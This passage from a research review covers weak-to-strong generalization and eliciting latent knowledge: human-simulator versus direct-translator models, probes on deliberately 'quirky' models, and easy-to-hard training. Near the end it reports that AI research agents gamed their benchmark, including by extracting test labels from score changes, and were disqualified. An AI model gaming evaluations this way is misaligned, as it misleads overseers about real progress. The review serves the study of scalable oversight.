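Pretraining exposes a student to common human misconceptions, so a few labels may be enough to make it copy them. Other human errors are less predictable. Suppose people label a set of yes-or-no questions and get 20% wrong, with 12 points coming from slips on questions that most people get right and 8 from misconceptions that nearly everyone shares. A student that learned to predict the most common human answer would avoid the slips and be wrong only 8% of the time. With a ceiling of 100%, its PGR would be 0.6. So even a high PGR with human labellers wouldn't show that the student had learned the intended concept, because it could have learned what people usually say instead of what is true.

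On some tasks, the goal is to predict people's judgments. In the reward-modelling experiments of Burns and colleagues, the true labels were people's own rankings of chatbot responses, so sharing people's mistakes about which response was better could not lower a student's score.

### Translating or simulating

The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues explains in more detail how a system could learn to imitate people. It describes the system guarding the diamond and the person questioning it as networks of variables, in which evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of others. The system might have a variable for what is at each position in the building, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is.

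The direct translator computes the person's variable from everything the system has concluded about the building, for example by checking each position until it finds the diamond. The human simulator runs a model of human reasoning on only the system's planned actions and the video. It does not use the system's conclusions, even if the system has concluded that the diamond was stolen.

Even if people label only the cases where they can be sure of the answer, the human simulator would fit the labels as well as the direct translator does. Christiano and colleagues suggest collecting such labels by letting a less capable AI operate the vault during training, so that any tampering with the cameras is easy to notice. They find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the system has to understand the room anyway to predict the video, but they can't rule out the human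 simulator.

A later proposal was to reward answers that are hard to predict or that change with the system's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample. When the video is compatible with several situations, a human simulator could use the internal state as a random number to pick one. Its answers would then vary as required without being any more honest, and this strategy could still be simpler and faster than translating.

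### Truthful for Alice, wrong for Bob

Whether training leads to the truth or an imitation is partly an empirical question. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues studied it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), using models they had deliberately trained to give wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a consistent but wrong rule when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. On questions about capitals, he accepts whichever city has the most people.

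The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only prompts with Alice's name. In these prompts the correct answer and the model's own output almost always match, so a probe could learn to detect either one. On prompts with Bob's name, where the two can differ, a probe that had learned to detect the correct answer would still give it, while a probe that had learned to detect the model's output would repeat Bob's errors.

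In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a stricter test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on true labels in Alice's contexts. Averaged over the datasets, the probes in this test recovered 75% of the gap.

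Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead, so the researchers picked the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. This rule needs no labels for Bob's questions. Replacing the small low-rank updates used in the main experiments with full fine-tuning lowered the best method's share of the gap from 76% to 69%. In a test on one model, varying the wording of the prompts lowered the average over all methods from 63% to 41%. Most of that drop came from methods that don't use labels, such as contrast-consistent search (CCS).

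Surprisingly, CCS also did worse when its training included hard questions. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. This matters because the main attraction of a method without labels is that it can use questions nobody can answer.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned the normal pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could show people which answers to distrust, though it can't supply the right answers.

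These results are good evidence that a model can keep a readable representation of the truth while its output is wrong. But the experimental setup was more favourable than real human supervision would be. The models had trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, which probably strengthened their representation of the truth, whereas a student trained only on human labels might never get a correct label for a hard question. The probes also learned from correct labels. Bob's errors follow one simple rule per dataset and his name signals when that rule applies, while human misconceptions have no such marker.

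Later work has extended the approach to other kinds of hidden knowledge. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the external probe with a second persona inside the model, which can access the model's internal states.

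### Labels for easy questions only

If people label only what they understand, the labels can be almost free of errors. The student then has to carry what it learns over to harder questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that it often does. They gave models up to 70 billion parameters in size easy examples, such as high-school science questions or arithmetic problems with two or three steps, and tested them on college questions or problems with six to eleven steps. Their measure compares this with training on hard examples:

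supervision gap recovered = (easy − zero-shot) / (hard − zero-shot)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions, measured after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training. The result was usually between 70% and 100%.

PGR takes the weak supervisor's accuracy as its baseline, whereas the measure used by Hase and colleagues takes the untrained model's. Suppose a strong model scores 60% without training, 68% after easy examples and 70% after hard ones, and a weak supervisor scores 50%. The measure used by Hase and colleagues gives 80%, and the PGR is 0.9. But the untrained model would already have a PGR of 0.5, so more than half of the 0.9 doesn't come from the labels.

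Hase and colleagues also found that easy data can be the better choice when hard data is more expensive or has more wrong labels. Wrong labels are a realistic concern, since even people who have a physics doctorate or are working towards one can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics problems wrong. Hase and colleagues propose that easy data works because it brings out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. Ten examples in a prompt were enough in some of their tests, which fits this explanation.

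Burns and colleagues had less success with chess. They trained models on puzzles with low difficulty ratings, which are based on how often human players solve each puzzle. The models improved on average, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, but harder training examples generally raised accuracy further.

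Other results from 2024 were mixed as well. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that models that write solutions to mathematics problems did worse when they moved between easy and hard problems, in either direction. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) summarize that work in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* and say that reward models that judge solutions can generalize better.

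Kordi and colleagues also question what "easy" means. They took the answers of thousands of language models to questions from six datasets and estimated each question's difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. The researchers sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones, and some models did worse than they had without training.

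Some of this weakness may come from the small training sets, since four of the six datasets have fewer than 150 questions per level. The way difficulty was measured probably matters too, because human ratings of difficulty were only weakly related to difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Questions that people find easy may therefore include many that models find hard, which may make generalizing from them to hard questions easier than it seems. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Hase and colleagues saw similar results with a model-based measure of difficulty.

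When people supervise a model, the relevant difficulty is how hard a question is for people, because that determines which labels are reliable. If people can correctly label questions that models find hard, their labels could cover much of the range of difficulty that Kordi and colleagues recommend for training. That won't help with a task where people can't label any of the difficult cases.

The training method could also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler problems in a planning task. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which is the standard way to train on weak labels, improved performance on harder problems, and reinforcement learning worked best. Transfer was close to zero or negative when the test problems needed the same procedure but presented it in a different form. A student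 model could therefore handle harder versions of familiar questions but still fail when the hard cases look different from the easy ones.

### Abilities that nobody has demonstrated

Most of these hard questions still have answers that somebody has written down. A model that learns to answer college science questions from high-school examples was probably pretrained on college textbooks. Burns and colleagues expect this pretraining leakage to matter less for superhuman abilities, which a model might acquire by trial and error or by finding patterns that no person has described. The weak labels would then have to bring out an ability that nobody demonstrated in the pretraining data.

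For such tasks, the two differences between small models and people would reinforce each other. The pretraining text would contain few correct answers to make the truth salient and many human opinions for the student to imitate.

The earlier experiment in which AlexNet supervised two larger vision models avoided this kind of leakage. Burns and colleagues chose students trained with DINO, a method that learns from images alone, so the students had never seen object names or any other classification labels. Both still beat AlexNet when their probes were trained on 40,000 of its labels, with PGRs of about 0.58 and 0.42.

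The students must have used distinctions they had found in the pictures, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require demonstrations of the task. But the experiment answers only part of the worry, because the pictures may have made human categories unusually easy to find. People can recognize the objects in them, and photographers tend to frame things that people have names for.

The experiment also doesn't address imitation, because the DINO models were no more likely to have learned to imitate AlexNet in pretraining than a language model is to have learned to imitate a small model. Testing both problems together would require a student whose pretraining data contains many of its supervisor's answers but few correct answers. Researchers could create one by adding a small model's answers to the pretraining data and removing text that contains the right answers.

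### Better methods and the same supervisor

The high scores that AI agents reached in 2026 also come from experiments with a small model as the supervisor. Wen and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Qwen model with 4 billion. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 raised the PGR on chat data from 0.23 to 0.97. The agents shared their findings and worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

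For the tests on mathematics and code, the researchers adjusted the settings of the agents' methods but not the methods themselves. The best method worked on both tasks, but Anthropic reports that another had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse. That method relied on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate on code.

One of the agents' methods shows how such a student can correct its supervisor. It prompts the untrained strong model to judge which response is better, using several prompts and both orders of the responses. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example and combines the two judgements using Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, while the supervisor labels B as better and is right on 70% of such examples. The odds for A are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1,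 so the new label gives A a probability of 63%. If the strong model had given A only 55%, the new label would give B a probability of 66%.

This method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, was the one that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4. The gain there was half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. They explain that the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 55% case. They suspect that they didn't draw out those preferences well, since they only asked the model to choose A or B in a single step. One failed attempt doesn't rule out the approach for large models, but so far there is no positive result at that scale.

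With human supervisors, the method could also reinforce common misconceptions. It corrects a label when the strong model confidently predicts a different one. If the model has learned a misconception from human text, its prediction will match the label from a supervisor who holds it, and training will make the model more confident in the wrong label.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each question. On code, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the PGR changed. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. In a follow-up from August, Anthropic (2026) had agents reduce specific alignment failures, and chose tasks where an objective benchmark measures whether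 a fix works. That makes the research safer to automate, but the tasks don't involve a fallible human judge.

### People as weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues suggested testing this directly by having third graders label data for the strongest available models, but left it to future work. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) also leaves human labels to further research, and mentions annotators' biases and differences in expertise as likely difficulties. Its method is to ask the supervisor the same question several times and give less weight to unreliable answers. With people, this would catch slips but not misconceptions, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer will repeat it.

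Some of the closest evidence comes from research on internal coherence maximization, in which people guessed whether a blog post's author was a man. But the comparison model trained on true labels, so the result doesn't show what a student would have learned from those people's guesses.

Researchers could test this by adapting "sandwiching", in which the model knows more about a task than its human supervisors but less than experts, whose answers researchers use only for scoring. Non-experts could label a few thousand questions from such a task, and a student model could train on their labels. A second copy of the student would train on equally accurate labels from a small model, and a third on true labels with the same number of random errors. If human errors are especially easy to copy, the student trained on human labels should do worst.

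The most informative questions would be ones that most non-experts get wrong in the same way. A student that has learned to predict people would repeat the popular answer, while one that has learned the truth would reject it. The test would still need questions that experts can answer, and some of those answers will probably be in the pretraining text.
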